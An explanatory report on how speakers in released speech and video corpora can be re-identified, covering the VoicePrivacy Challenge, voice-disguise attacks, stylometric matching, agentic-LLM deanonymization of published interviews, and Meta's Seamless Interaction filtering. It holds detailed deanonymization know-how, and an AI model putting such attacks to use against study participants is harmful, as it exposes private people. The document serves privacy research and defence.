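The clinical study probably understates the risk for conversational corpora, because its adversary had one clip per unknown speaker and could not tell which clips belonged together. When Vauquier and colleagues averaged three or 30 clips per speaker, their success rates were as high as 94 to 95%. Thirty of their clips last about two and a half minutes, and most people talk for longer than that in a half-hour call. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, found that extra clips helped greatly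 even with disguised voices.

The clinical study also left out faces. Lin and colleagues found that face matching performed about as well as voice matching on the same videos, and also became less accurate with more candidates. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) explains that a larger collection of faces is more likely to contain a strong lookalike. But someone who looks like a participant will often sound different, so a searcher with video can check the face and voice against each other.

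In recorded conversation, a searcher can use people's words as well as their voices. The Mayo patients mostly repeated set phrases that revealed nothing about their lives, whereas people in a conversational corpus talk about their jobs and families. How they phrase things also helps identify them. Bäckström and colleagues found less identifying information in wording than in speaker embeddings, but a searcher can combine the two.

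All these tests assume that someone tries to identify the speakers. Wiepert and colleagues note that most researchers who receive a dataset have no reason to do so, and that contracts and monitoring discourage those who do. They worry more about public releases, because companies have already collected billions of photographs from the web to build search engines for faces. A similar engine for voices would probably include public research recordings, so a person trying to identify an unknown caller could find a study participant by accident. They consider consent to public release problematic because nobody can tell participants how large the risk will be years later.

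## The VoicePrivacy Challenge and tests on telephone calls: what voice disguise protects

Voice disguise replaces the speaker's voice in a recording with another voice and keeps the words. Engineers usually call this voice anonymisation, but strictly it is de-identification, because the speaker often remains identifiable. It is an obvious defence against software that matches undisguised voices. Speech researchers have measured how well it works since 2020 in a series of contests called the VoicePrivacy Challenge. The best systems protect speakers well in short clips of people reading aloud, but much less in whole conversations, where someone trying to identify a speaker can combine many of her remarks and study her phrasing as well as how she sounds.

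### A contest between users and attackers

The challenge treats privacy as a game between a user and an attacker. The user disguises each clip of speech before sharing it, for example so that software can transcribe it. The attacker has ordinary recordings of known people and tries to work out which of them is speaking in the disguised clips. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 contest, in which 13 teams entered 36 systems. Each system had to hide the speaker's identity while preserving the words and the emotion. It also had to either choose a new voice for each clip independently or use a single voice for everybody.

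The privacy score is the attacker's equal error rate (EER), so a perfect disguise scores 50%. To check that the words survive, a speech recogniser transcribes the disguised clips, and the organisers calculate its word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

For emotion, software sorts clips into neutral, sad, angry and happy. The score is the share it gets right for each emotion, averaged over the four, so guessing gives 25%.

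Much depends on what the attacker does with the disguise. Researchers distinguish three kinds of attacker:

- An uninformed attacker compares the disguised clip with ordinary recordings, as if nobody had altered it.
- A lazy-informed attacker first runs the ordinary recordings through the same disguise, so that both sides have similar distortions. The matching software has still learned only from undisguised speech.
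- A semi-informed attacker also retrains the software on disguised speech, so that it learns which traces of a voice survive. This attacker still doesn't know which new voice the system picked for a particular clip.

The 2024 contest assumed a semi-informed attacker. This assumption is also sensible for an open corpus, because researchers normally publish their methods and anyone can download some of the voice disguise software.

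### How a disguise works

The simplest disguises alter the sound directly, for instance by shifting the spectral peaks that give a voice its character. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, tested one such method for the fourth contest, which began in March 2026. It raised the attacker's EER only from 3.9% to 4.7%, while the word error rate rose from 1.8% to 10%. Because the speech became harder to transcribe but hardly any harder to match to its speaker, corpus makers who only distort a voice may gain very little privacy.

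Most teams in 2024 used voice conversion, which has three steps:

1. Separate programs extract the speech sounds, the pitch and the speaker embedding.
2. The system swaps the embedding for another one. A standard version finds the 200 voices in a collection that least resemble the speaker, picks 100 of them at random and averages them.
3. A synthesiser turns the speech sounds, the pitch and the new embedding back into audio.

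This process can preserve much of the original timing and intonation. It also leaves some traces of the speaker, because no program can completely separate what people say from how they say it.

In the other main design, a speech recogniser transcribes the words and a text-to-speech program reads them out in another voice. In the strictest version, only text passes from the first program to the second, so the original accent, pitch and pauses disappear along with the voice. Any word the recogniser gets wrong will also be wrong in the released recording.

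### Results on short clips

The 2024 privacy test used audiobook recordings of 40 people, and the emotion test used conversations between ten actors. These are the scores for the original speech and four of the stronger systems:

| Version of the speech | Attacker's EER | Word error rate | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| Voice conversion with blended voices | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
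| Neural codec | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| Random mix of conversion and transcription | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Transcription, then synthesis | 49.5% | 3.75% | 31% |

The attacker was practically guessing against the last system. The speech recogniser's errors doubled, but only from about one word in 54 to one in 27. Emotion largely disappeared, and the software identified almost none of the sad clips as sad.

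The mixed system chooses between the two methods at random for each clip, which is why its emotion score falls between theirs. The codec system compresses speech into a string of codes and rebuilds it with a different speaker identity. It has the best balance in the table, but its makers did not prepare the attacker's training material as the rules required, which may have made the attacker too weak.

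Software produced all these scores. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports that in the first contest, which also used human listeners, every system made speech less natural and harder to understand. The 2024 contest had no listening test, and a speech recogniser's word error rate does not always reflect how well people understand the speech.

The attacker in 2024 was also weaker than it could have been. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) invited teams to break seven of the disguises. The best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25 to 44% of its earlier value. The organizers concluded that researchers had overestimated the protection, though the best disguises still kept the EER above 25%.

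The later summary of the 2024 contest puts the four leading systems in this test at 20% or more after the attacks in one passage, but below 20% in its conclusion. If the 2025 figures are right, the first range must be correct, because the systems started at 40% or more and a 44% cut would leave at least 22%.

None of the attacks targeted the strictest transcription system on its own. For the 2026 contest, Miao and colleagues tested a similar design against a stronger, semi-informed attacker. The EER was 46 to 47% for French, Spanish and German but only 23% for English. They do not explain the difference. The words of the audiobooks may have helped to identify their readers, since little else of the original recordings remained. Dufour and colleagues cite an earlier study of the challenge's test clips in which the words alone identified some speakers.

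### Recognising callers by their wording

A short remark usually contains too few words to show a speaker's style, but a whole conversation may contain enough. Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-Form Audio*, tested this on disguised telephone calls from the Fisher corpus. They transcribed each caller's speech automatically and had a synthesiser read it out in a voice blended from those of five or six celebrities.

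The researchers then ran 1,944 trials, each pairing an undisguised call with a disguised one. In 959 pairs, the same person spoke about two different topics, and in the other 985, two people spoke about the same topic. An attacker who matched topics would therefore do badly, so attackers had to rely on the speakers' habits of vocabulary and grammar.

To identify callers by their wording, an attacker transcribed the disguised calls again and turned each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its style, the written equivalent of a speaker embedding. The method comes from software that recognises authors on Reddit. The new voice defeated the attacker who used sound, but the attacker who used wording could still pick out callers, and became more accurate with each additional batch of utterances (short stretches of one person's talk).

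### Pooling sound, rhythm and words

Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026). They disguised Fisher calls with a system designed for live use, which gave each utterance a different voice, and tested their attacks on 1,753 callers. Utterances in the Fisher transcripts that Aggazzotti and colleagues used averaged about nine words or word fragments, so 15 utterances would come to roughly a minute of talk.

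These are the EERs for attacks that used only sound:

| Attack | 5 utterances | 10 utterances | 15 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised calls against ordinary ones, simple averaging | 40.6% | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Lazy-informed, simple averaging | 43.8% | 40.3% | 37.6% |
| Semi-informed, simple averaging | 18.7% | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Semi-informed, better pooling | 15.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| No disguise, better pooling | 3.3% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

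Simple averaging computes an embedding for each utterance and takes the mean. The better method joins the short slices of sound from all the utterances before computing a single embedding, which loses less detail. Retraining the software on disguised speech made by far the biggest difference. Testing only the first two attacks would have made this disguise look fairly safe.

Voice matching with an EER of 7% can't by itself identify a speaker in a large corpus. It would produce about 100 false matches in a corpus of CANDOR's size, but only about one if facts about the speaker had already narrowed the search to 15 people.

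Garg and colleagues also report that using words as well as sound reduced the EER "by over 15%" with only five utterances. This is a relative reduction, from 43.8% to 37.2%. With 15 utterances, the EER was 22.6% for words and sound together, compared with 37.6% for simple averaging of sound. Combining sound with pitch, speaking rate and the share of voiced sound gave an EER of 25.2%.

Most of this improvement may come from better pooling. A lazy-informed attack that used only sound, but joined the slices first, had an EER of 37.1% with five utterances and 22.8% with 15, almost the same as sound and words together. The researchers trained the two systems differently, so the comparison is rough. Words helped much more when the attacker compared disguised calls with ordinary ones. With 15 utterances, wording alone gave an EER of 26.5%, against 39.3% for sound. The researchers did not report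 a semi-informed attack that combined sound and words, so 7% may not be the lowest rate an attacker could reach.

Real searches would be harder in one respect, because both recordings in these tests were Fisher calls. An attacker with a podcast would have to match it to a telephone call, where people may speak quite differently. The disguise may also have been weaker than one that can process a whole recording before producing any sound. But corpus makers can't solve the problem by giving each utterance a new voice, as this system did. A usable conversational corpus has to show who is speaking when, so an attacker would know which utterances to pool.

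### Paraphrase as protection

Aggazzotti and colleagues proposed rewriting the transcript before the synthesiser reads it. They told language models to change the style, alter the length of utterances and replace identifying details with invented ones. GPT-4o-mini rewrote one utterance at a time. GPT-5 and Gemma 3, a small model that researchers can run on their own computers, rewrote longer passages.

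All the rewriting methods reduced the accuracy of attacks that identify speakers by their wording to close to chance. Rewriting one utterance at a time was the least effective, probably because it kept the larger pattern of the conversation. When the researchers changed both the wording and the voice, the equal error rate (EER) rose above 50%.

These results apply only to an uninformed attacker, who compares paraphrased calls with ordinary transcripts. An attacker who knew about the paraphrasing could rewrite the known transcripts with the same model and retrain the style software on the results. Aggazzotti and colleagues warn that such attacks may work better. Since retraining made such a difference for disguised voices, corpus makers should not rely on the near-chance figure until someone has tried retraining on paraphrased text.

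The choice of model also affects privacy. To use GPT-5, a team has to send the original conversation to an outside company, which the speakers may not have agreed to. Gemma 3 avoids this and protected callers nearly as well.

Paraphrasing hides a person's style of speech better than it hides facts about her life. A good paraphrase of the nurse's conversation would still mention her job and her twins, unless the model flagged these facts as identifying and changed them. The trials did not test how well paraphrasing hides such facts, because the attack relied on habits of speech and did not look anything up.

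The attack on Anthropic's released interviews shows that the facts people mention can identify them. Of the 125 scientists interviewed, 24 mentioned published work, and *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* reports that the attack found the specific publication for six of them. Some of these publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. In several cases, follow-up questions had drawn out some of the identifying details, as friendly listeners' questions do in everyday conversation.

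Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised those who wanted anonymity not to share identifying information. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That describes redaction accurately, but some participants had read an assurance that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them, and could easily have taken this as a promise of anonymity. The company clarified the dataset's description and, as of January 8, 2026, had done nothing further. Wen and Li also notified Anthropic of their later matches and withheld the names they found, partly because a wrong match could harm someone who had never taken part.

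### What averages hide

An attack's average success rate doesn't show whether some speakers have no protection. An attack that succeeds half the time might identify each speaker in half of its attempts, or it might identify the same half of the speakers every time. Protection was also uneven, though less severely, in the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge. One disguise protected women better than men, with an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men, and another protected men better, with an EER of 24% for women and 37% for men.

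Dufour and colleagues looked at individual speakers. They disguised the voices of 4,949 Common Voice volunteers with two systems and attacked each system with three kinds of semi-informed matching software, using one, three or five clips per person, for a total of 18 settings. In each setting, they searched for every person 55 times, among 21 to 22,024 candidates, and counted how often the right person ranked first.

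With one clip, the attacker almost never found most people, but with five clips, which last only about 25 seconds in total, most people ranked first in all 55 searches. The clips were sentences read aloud, so the test does not cover the extra clues in conversation.

The researchers then asked whether the same people were always at risk. They counted speakers as easy to find in a setting if they ranked in roughly the top quarter. Only five people were easy to find in all 18 settings, while 87% were easy to find in at least one. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the combination of disguise, attacker and amount of speech, as well as on the voice.

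This is broadly right, but the counts make the risk look more changeable than it is. If someone drew a random quarter of the speakers 18 times, almost nobody would be in every draw and more than 99% would be in at least one. The study found 166 people who were hard to find in all 18 settings, far more than chance would produce even if ties made some groups larger than a quarter, so some voices probably are easier to disguise than others.

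A corpus team could run several attacks on its disguised recordings and withhold those of any speaker the attacks identify. This would catch the most obvious failures but guarantee little to the remaining speakers, because switching the matching software alone replaced many of the people in the easy-to-find group.

### A mathematical guarantee for the voice

All these tests measure protection against particular attackers, and a better attacker may always appear. Differential privacy guarantees protection against any attacker by limiting how much a released result can depend on the private information behind it. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues, November 2026) applied it to speaker embeddings.

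Suppose A is a disguise that involves some randomness, x and x′ are any two possible inputs, such as the voices of two different people, and S is any set of possible results. The disguise satisfies the guarantee if

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) ∈ S]

In other words, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely for one speaker as for another. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. If an attacker initially considers two people equally likely to be the speaker, the released voice can raise the probability for one of them to at most 52% with a budget of 0.1, 73% with a budget of 1, and 99.995% with a budget of 10.

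The researchers first tried adding random noise to the speaker embedding, with poor results. Attacks came close to chance only when the budget fell to about 2,500, a level at which the guarantee is meaningless. By then the noise had probably damaged the embedding too badly for the synthesiser to imitate anyone properly. Even so, in the strictest test, in which everyone read the same words, a lazy-informed attacker who accepted only 1% of different-speaker pairs could confirm 20 to 30% of same-speaker pairs.

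Their better method replaces the speaker's embedding with that of a donor, chosen by a weighted lottery from 527 people in a public collection. Each donor's weight is

weight = e^(ε × s / 4)

where s is the cosine similarity between the donor's voice and the speaker's. With a budget of 1, the most similar voice possible is only about 1.6 times as likely to win as the least similar one. Larger budgets favour donors who sound like the speaker.

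In tests, attacks on this method did no better than chance up to a budget of about 100, but the formal guarantee at 100 is meaningless because e^100 is a 44-digit number. A meaningful guarantee needs a budget of around 1 or less, which means choosing the donor almost at random. Choosing entirely at random would bring the budget down to zero. The method is therefore worth using only if researchers need the new voice to resemble the old one, and that resemblance reduces privacy.

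The budget also depends on how often the system draws a donor. Drawing a new one for each of a speaker's 100 utterances, with a budget of 1 per draw, can bring the total to 100, while drawing one donor and reusing it keeps the total at 1. A team building a conversational corpus can reuse donors because it knows who is speaking, and listeners would find the conversation much easier to follow. The team must keep the list linking speakers to donors secret.

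The guarantee covers only the voice. The system releases the transcript unchanged, so it does not hide a speaker's wording or the facts of anyone's life. Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested the system on people reading sentences and did not try a semi-informed attacker. The guarantee does not depend on that test, but the evidence for any further protection does.

Donors get no protection, because the released recordings use their real voices. If the nurse's conversation were released in a donor's voice, the donor's friends might think the donor had criticised a brother for lying to his insurers. Software searching for the donor could also find the recording. Tsaprazlis and colleagues recommend synthetic voices where the licence for the donors' recordings does not cover this use. A licence is a low standard, because someone who agreed to share recordings did not necessarily agree to have other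 people's confessions read out in their voice. Artificial voices, or blends of many people's voices, seem the better choice for any corpus of private conversation.

### What researchers lose

The strongest disguises remove much of what makes recorded conversation worth studying. Suppose one speaker talks for 2 seconds and the other answers 0.2 seconds later. If the synthesiser takes 2.3 seconds to say the first speaker's words and the answer stays where it was, the two now overlap by 0.1 seconds. If an editor moves the answer to make room, the editor has set the length of the pause. Either way, researchers can't use the recording to study how people time their turns.

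Keeping the original rhythm weakens the disguise. The 2026 challenge offers two versions of the same transcription-and-synthesis system in four languages. One passes the original length of each speech sound to the synthesiser, along with an altered form of the pitch and loudness, and has an average EER of 11.8%. The other generates all of these from the text, and its EER is 40.5%. Miao and colleagues list both only as starting points for contestants, but the gap means that researchers who need rhythm and melody have to accept far less privacy.

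Overlapping speech is also hard to disguise. Tomashenko and colleagues say that the systems in the 2024 contest handle one speaker at a time and cannot yet be applied directly to people talking over each other. Disguise is much easier when each speaker has a separate track, as in Fisher and CANDOR, than when one microphone records a family breakfast. Even with separate tracks, a microphone may pick up the other person.

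Paraphrasing does even more damage because it changes the words themselves. Paraphrasing with GPT-5 cut the average utterance in the Fisher calls from 9.4 words or word fragments to 5.6. Aggazzotti and colleagues warn that paraphrasing may lose sarcasm and shades of meaning. They also note that strong protection may require merging short utterances and removing listeners' brief signals, such as "mhm". Researchers could not have used a paraphrased CANDOR to show that white participants gave fewer of these signals to Black partners than to white ones.

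Standard quality scores may not reflect this loss, and can even rise because of it. Software that predicts how natural listeners will find a recording gave the disguised Fisher calls 3.1 out of 5 and the originals 2.1. The synthetic speech was cleaner, partly because the synthesiser was trained on high-quality recordings and possibly because it dropped hesitations. Dropping them would make the disguised calls less useful than the originals to linguists who study hesitation.

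Disguised recordings are still useful for some research. A careful paraphrase could be enough to study which topics strangers choose, and voice conversion may keep enough timing for some studies of pauses. A team could release a disguised version openly and keep the originals under controlled access, but readers who doubted a finding about pauses or laughter would have to apply for the originals to check it.

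## Meta's Seamless Interaction dataset: filtering 14,000 hours before an open release

Meta released its Seamless Interaction dataset in June 2025 under an open licence that lets anyone copy it, and left the speakers' voices, faces and words unaltered. To protect the speakers, it first deleted the conversations in which its checks had found something sensitive.

### What Meta recorded

*Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi et al., 2025) describes 4,065 hours of conversation by 4,284 adults, almost five times as many hours as CANDOR. Contractors recorded the conversations in ten American cities between June 2024 and May 2025. In each session, two people spent about an hour on a series of prompts, each leading to a conversation or game of 2 to 10 minutes. In one, a participant was asked to describe being criticised unfairly.

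Student0809's *Seamless Interaction Dataset* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models, reproduces Meta's documentation. The documentation lists 1080p video and 48 kHz sound for each speaker, along with transcripts and software estimates of the speaker's posture, gaze and emotions, many of them made 30 times a second. The dataset records how the two people knew each other, if they did. Just over half of the participants completed a 60-question personality test, and their scores are included.

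Each file name contains codes for the contractor or site, the session and the participant, so users can gather almost everything one person said. The average participant took part in 2.4 sessions and appears in nearly two hours of released conversation. That is far more than the few short clips that were enough to match many voices in speaker identification tests.

### What participants agreed to

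Participants were paid and signed a consent form covering the collection and use of their voice and image. Agrawal and colleagues do not reproduce the form, so it is unclear whether it mentioned open release or the training of lifelike avatars. In a welcome speech, a moderator told participants that the project aimed to "study how humans use visual cues in communication". That was true, but Meta also wanted to use the recordings to build virtual agents.

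The moderator watched the whole session and asked participants not to mention phone numbers, addresses or email addresses, their own or anyone else's. Contractors had a longer list of subjects for participants to avoid, including health, money, politics, religion, sexual orientation and criminal records. If somebody mentioned one of these, the moderator was supposed to have the passage cut and remind both speakers of the rule. The welcome speech also encouraged people to express their true feelings, which made this harder. Moderators also had to log when each conversation began and ended, and errors in timing or in matching prompts to conversations affect about 10% of the released interactions. Moderators probably missed some personal details as well.

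Meta withheld recordings from between prompts, when people read the next prompt, took a break or talked to the moderator. This protects speakers when they may have thought nothing they said would be used. But the released data may include some of this talk because of the timing errors, and Agrawal and colleagues say they may explore the rest in future releases.

Some participants came back about a day later to watch selected moments and describe what they had been feeling. Meta could have asked them during that visit, with little extra effort, whether they still agreed to the release, but the published procedure, like CANDOR's, doesn't include that question.

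### A third of the talk was improvised

Meta's *Modeling natural conversational dynamics with Seamless Interaction* (2025), which announced the release, describes about a third of the conversations as "scripted" and presents this as a way to protect anonymity. It also says that professional actors improvised about a third of the dataset. The figures in the technical report support the second description, with improvised conversations making up 1,320 of the 4,065 hours (32%) and 27% of the individual interactions.

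The actors received a situation and a manner, such as a humble citizen questioning a decisive council member, but no lines. The technical report uses "script" to mean the list of prompts for a session, which ordinary participants also had. Agrawal and colleagues say they hired actors to capture behaviour such as bullying or paranoia without putting untrained people through it.

Role-play gives speakers some protection, since a confession may be invented. However, the actors drew on their own experiences, and in a minority of the improvised conversations one of the two speakers was not an actor. Some released transcripts of improvised conversations contain what sound like true stories about the speakers' own lives. A viewer can't always tell which stories are true, and a participant could also suffer if an acquaintance believed an invented one.

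### Three checks before release

Meta had more than 14,000 hours of raw footage to check. CANDOR's team watched every call and removed those it flagged, but Agrawal and colleagues decided that watching everything was beyond their reach. They combined three checks:

1. People reviewed random 30-second clips taken from each video. They looked for sensitive or offensive material and for technical faults.
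2. A speech recogniser transcribed every conversation, and a language model searched the transcripts for sensitive and offensive remarks.
3. A model that can process video examined the footage of both speakers side by side, using a written list of things to look for.

If any of the three flagged an interaction for sensitive material, Meta removed the whole interaction, which cut several hundred hours from the dataset. Each removal lost little research material, since the average released interaction lasts less than four minutes, and it also took out later remarks that might have referred back to the sensitive one.

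The privacy checks don't account for most of the gap between 14,000 hours and the 4,065 released. The larger figure probably counts the two speakers' cameras separately, and on that basis the release contains about 8,130 hours of footage. Faulty recordings and the time between prompts must explain much of the rest.

Human reviewers checked hundreds of hours, a small part of the footage. If someone gives her address once in a five-minute video, a reviewer who sees one random 30-second clip has roughly a one-in-ten chance of hearing it. So the protection depended mostly on the two models.

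### What an F1 score hides

Two measures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of sensitive interactions that it finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Agrawal and colleagues compared the models' answers with the human reviewers' and report F1 scores of 0.84 for the language model and 0.91 for the video model. They say that they cared most about recall, because missing a sensitive remark is worse than deleting a harmless one, but they do not publish the recall of either model. Filters with the same F1 score can differ greatly in how much they miss. Suppose 1,000 interactions contain something sensitive:

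| Filter | Found | Missed | Harmless interactions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags wrongly | 724 | 276 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Errs equally in both directions | 840 | 160 | 160 | 0.84 |
| Never misses | 1,000 | 0 | 381 | 0.84 |

A model with an F1 score of 0.84 could therefore have missed anywhere from none to about 28% of the sensitive interactions. The video model, which scored 0.91, could have missed up to about 17%. It is also unclear whether the scores cover only sensitive material or include easier questions the models answered, such as whether both people's hands were visible.

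Using several checks should reduce the number of misses. As an illustration, suppose that 5,000 interactions contained a sensitive detail, and that the language model caught 80% of them and the video model caught 90%. If their misses were unrelated, both models would miss 2% of the interactions, leaving 100 in the release. If the language model also missed everything the video model missed, 500 would remain. The true overlap would probably lie between these two cases, since some details, such as a mumbled address, are hard for both models to detect.

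Meta's volunteers also reviewed a sample of the clips that the models had flagged. That can reveal false alarms, but not the details that every check missed. To estimate how often that happened, people would need to watch a random sample of the interactions that passed. Watching a thousand would take one person about 63 hours, less than two working weeks. Even if the viewer found nothing, the true rate would only be probably below about three in 1,000, which could still mean some 190 interactions across the release. Agrawal and colleagues report no such check, though it would have been a small task for a project of this size.

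Automated review can be error-prone, as a smaller project shows. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, recorded video calls between people and AI agents and told the people not to share PII. A language model still rejected 131 of the 263 usable recordings, 81 of them for PII. When the researchers checked by hand, they reinstated 68 of the 131. The model had, for example, treated an agent's invented life story as personal information. By removing everything flagged, Meta accepts such mistakes in return for safety, which is the right choice when a mistaken release can't be undone.

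### Details outside the models' instructions

Recall also depends on what counts as sensitive. Meta's instructions to the language model covered only information about the speakers, "not other people in their story", except that the ethnicity category also mentioned their families. Meta told the model to answer that there was nothing sensitive if it was uncertain, which seems inconsistent with prioritizing recall. For health, Meta told it to flag severe or embarrassing illness but excluded mental health disorders.

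The video model's instructions were broader in that they did not limit it to facts about the speakers. They covered faith, sexual orientation, identification numbers, criminal records, citizenship, precise location and gender identity. But neither model's instructions listed names, phone numbers or email addresses. A model, moderator or human reviewer might still have caught a phone number, but at least some first names remain in the released transcripts.

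The nurse who talked about her night shifts, her twins and her brother's dispute with his insurers would probably have passed both models. Her remarks identify her only in combination, and some of them are about another person, her brother. The video model might have flagged the hospital as a precise location, but its instructions did not cover harmless facts that identify someone when combined. A filter that caught everything described in these instructions could still let through a conversation that identifies both the nurse and her brother.

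### Faces and voices stay in

Filtering conversations by topic cannot stop viewers from recognising a speaker. The data are de-identified in that codes replace the speakers' names, but the faces and voices are unaltered, so face and voice matching software could work on the files directly.

The professional actors may be the easiest participants to identify, even though their conversations are partly invented, because actors commonly post photographs and video clips under their own names to get work. Someone who compared Meta's recordings with those clips could expect a much larger overlap than in Wiepert and colleagues' main tests, and therefore more reliable matches.

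Releasing only the movement data would have hidden people's appearance, and Meta's body data even use the same body shape for everyone. But SICAGE, a project that shares movement and speech features without the original recordings, warns that such features may still contain information about identity.

Meta had taken more care with faces a year earlier. Meta's *MMCSG Dataset* (2024) describes conversations between pairs of paid, consenting people, one of whom wore smart glasses with a camera, seven microphones and motion sensors. Meta blurred the faces in the video and released the recordings for research under its own data licence. One intended use was captioning live conversation, which depends mainly on sound, so the blurring made the recordings little less useful for that purpose.

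Blurring also depends on recall, because software must find the face in every frame. A half-hour video at 30 frames a second has 54,000 frames. If the software found the face in 99.9% of them, 54 would still show it clearly, and a person searching for the speaker needs only one. Even perfect blurring leaves the voice, so MMCSG's participants could still be identified by voice matching. Blurring would have defeated the purpose of Seamless Interaction, since Meta wanted to teach models how people smile, nod and look at each other.

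### Imitating people in general and one person in particular

The models that Meta trained on the recordings take the speech of two people and generate facial expressions and gestures for one of them. Some versions also respond to the other person's facial expressions and movements. Separate software then turns the output into a video or a three-dimensional avatar. As with dialogue systems trained on telephone calls, the result need not look or sound like anyone in the recordings.

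Many voice-cloning systems first learn from a large number of speakers how speech varies between voices, and then need only a short recording of a new person to copy their voice. The dataset could support both steps, because it contains thousands of voices and has clean speech from each participant on a separate track, with a clear view of the face. A fraudster who recognised a participant would have ample material for impersonating them, but people with long videos of themselves online already face much the same risk.

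Most of the documented uses are less personal. *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, from the French AI laboratory Kyutai, presents a 2026 spoken dialogue model. Its developers extracted up to 2,000 segments of the conversations for each of four skills: handling pauses, taking turns, murmuring encouragement and coping with interruptions. The model learned better timing from these segments rather than a participant's voice. Kyutai still warns users not to impersonate people with it.

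Meta guards against deception by watermarking generated sound and video. Its software adds faint changes that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. These changes encode a short message, 16 bits long in sound and 128 in video, indicating the kind of source the material came from. Agrawal and colleagues further trained the detectors on compressed files, because ordinary compression can weaken a watermark.

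Watermarking is useful because software has trouble detecting unmarked fakes. When Barrington and colleagues tested four detectors on synthetic voices from live AI agents, the best detector had an equal error rate of 23% for one provider's agents and 26% for the other's. But watermarking covers only what Meta's own models produce. Someone who uses other software to clone a participant's voice from the recordings has no reason to add Meta's mark. Even on Meta's output, a watermark can show that a video is artificial only if somebody checks for it, and it does not show that the person in the video agreed to it.

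### Copies on Hugging Face and the open licence

Meta released the dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence for sharing creative work. According to the summary in Student0809's copy of the documentation, anyone may copy, redistribute and adapt the material for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and indicate changes. The summary includes neither the ban on identifying speakers that BetterUp imposes on users of CANDOR nor a requirement to delete a recording if a participant withdraws.

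Others have used this freedom to make new versions of the dataset. Benson, in *Seamless Interaction*, describes cutting the recordings into clips of 3 to 10 seconds, each with one participant's video and voice. Benson used the dataset's automatic emotion scores to give each clip one of eight labels, including anger, contempt and fear. The participant may never have felt the emotion, and an actor may have been following instructions, but a short clip removes the context that would show this. Benson kept the original participant codes and tells users to follow the original licence.

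The card for another repackaged version, *seamless-interaction*, describes sound files with the timing of every word and has the tags "speaker" and "evaluation". Its licence field contains only "other", so someone who finds this version first may not learn that commercial use is forbidden.

Rizzo's *Seamless Interactions Annotation Dataset* offers 1,233 sets of annotations on how pairs of speakers behave, without the videos. Users must request access and wait for permission. They can then look up the matching faces and voices in Meta's release, which is open to all.

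If a participant changed her mind and asked Meta to remove her files, Meta could do so and notify anyone it knew had a copy. Benson's version would be fairly easy to correct because it retains her code. But in rare cases two people in Meta's data share a code or one person has two, so deleting by code could miss some of her recordings or remove someone else's. Few people can store the complete dataset, which takes up about 27 terabytes, but a single interaction is only about 200 megabytes, so anybody might have hers. The licence lets them pass it on without telling Meta. An agreement that forbade redistribution would at least make it easier to know whom to ask to delete their copies.

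A consent form can separate keeping a recording from publishing it. Kyutai's *Privacy Policy* for a voice donation project lists training the laboratory's own speech models and publishing an open voice dataset as different purposes. For its own training, Kyutai keeps recordings for 15 years and promises to delete them if the donor withdraws. Kyutai also tells donors that the public dataset would include their speaker embeddings as well as their recordings. Volunteers who understand this difference might agree to the training but refuse publication.

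### Meta's case for releasing the data

Meta argues that virtual agents and avatars will need to respond naturally to people, and that researchers cannot study this without a large collection of recordings of people together in one room. People take turns differently and look in different places on video calls, so CANDOR is a poor substitute. Older face-to-face collections are much smaller. Meta calls its dataset the largest known of its kind, and hopes it will also help researchers who study language and behaviour.

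If Meta had kept the recordings private, only its own engineers could have used them, and outsiders could not have properly checked its results. Paying adults who agreed to be recorded is much fairer than collecting videos of people who never agreed, as VoxCeleb's makers did. No published account reports harm to a participant, but the release is only about a year and a half old and nobody tracks all the copies.

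The argument supports sharing the data with other researchers more strongly than it supports letting them all redistribute it. Meta already withholds about 56 hours to test future models on conversations they have not been trained on. It could also have released a small sample openly, from participants who specifically agreed, and required researchers to apply for the rest. Smaller laboratories would have had to wait for approval, but Meta would have known who held the recordings when a participant asked for them back.

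## HomeBank: day-long family recordings behind an access agreement

HomeBank is an archive of day-long recordings made at home by small devices that young children wear. To hear most of them, researchers must apply, complete research ethics training and sign an agreement. HomeBank has more reason to screen its users than Meta had, because a child's recorder picks up arguments, phone calls and bath time, and no moderator is there to steer people away from private subjects.

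### A recorder in a child's clothes

The usual recorder comes from the LENA Foundation, an American organisation that also developed software to analyse the sound. According to *HomeBank* (VanDam, Warlaumont and MacWhinney, 2026), a parent switches the device on when the child wakes and dresses the child in clothing made to hold it. The child wears it until a parent turns it off at the end of the day, up to 16 hours later.

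Software then cuts the sound into segments and labels each one by its source, such as the child wearing the recorder, another child, a woman, a man or the television. In one collection of 785 recordings, the average day has 29,047 segments. The labels show roughly who was talking and when, but not which segment contains a bank password or a quarrel. Researchers use the recordings to study how children, including those with hearing loss, learn to talk. Engineers have used them to build software that finds particular events in a day of sound.

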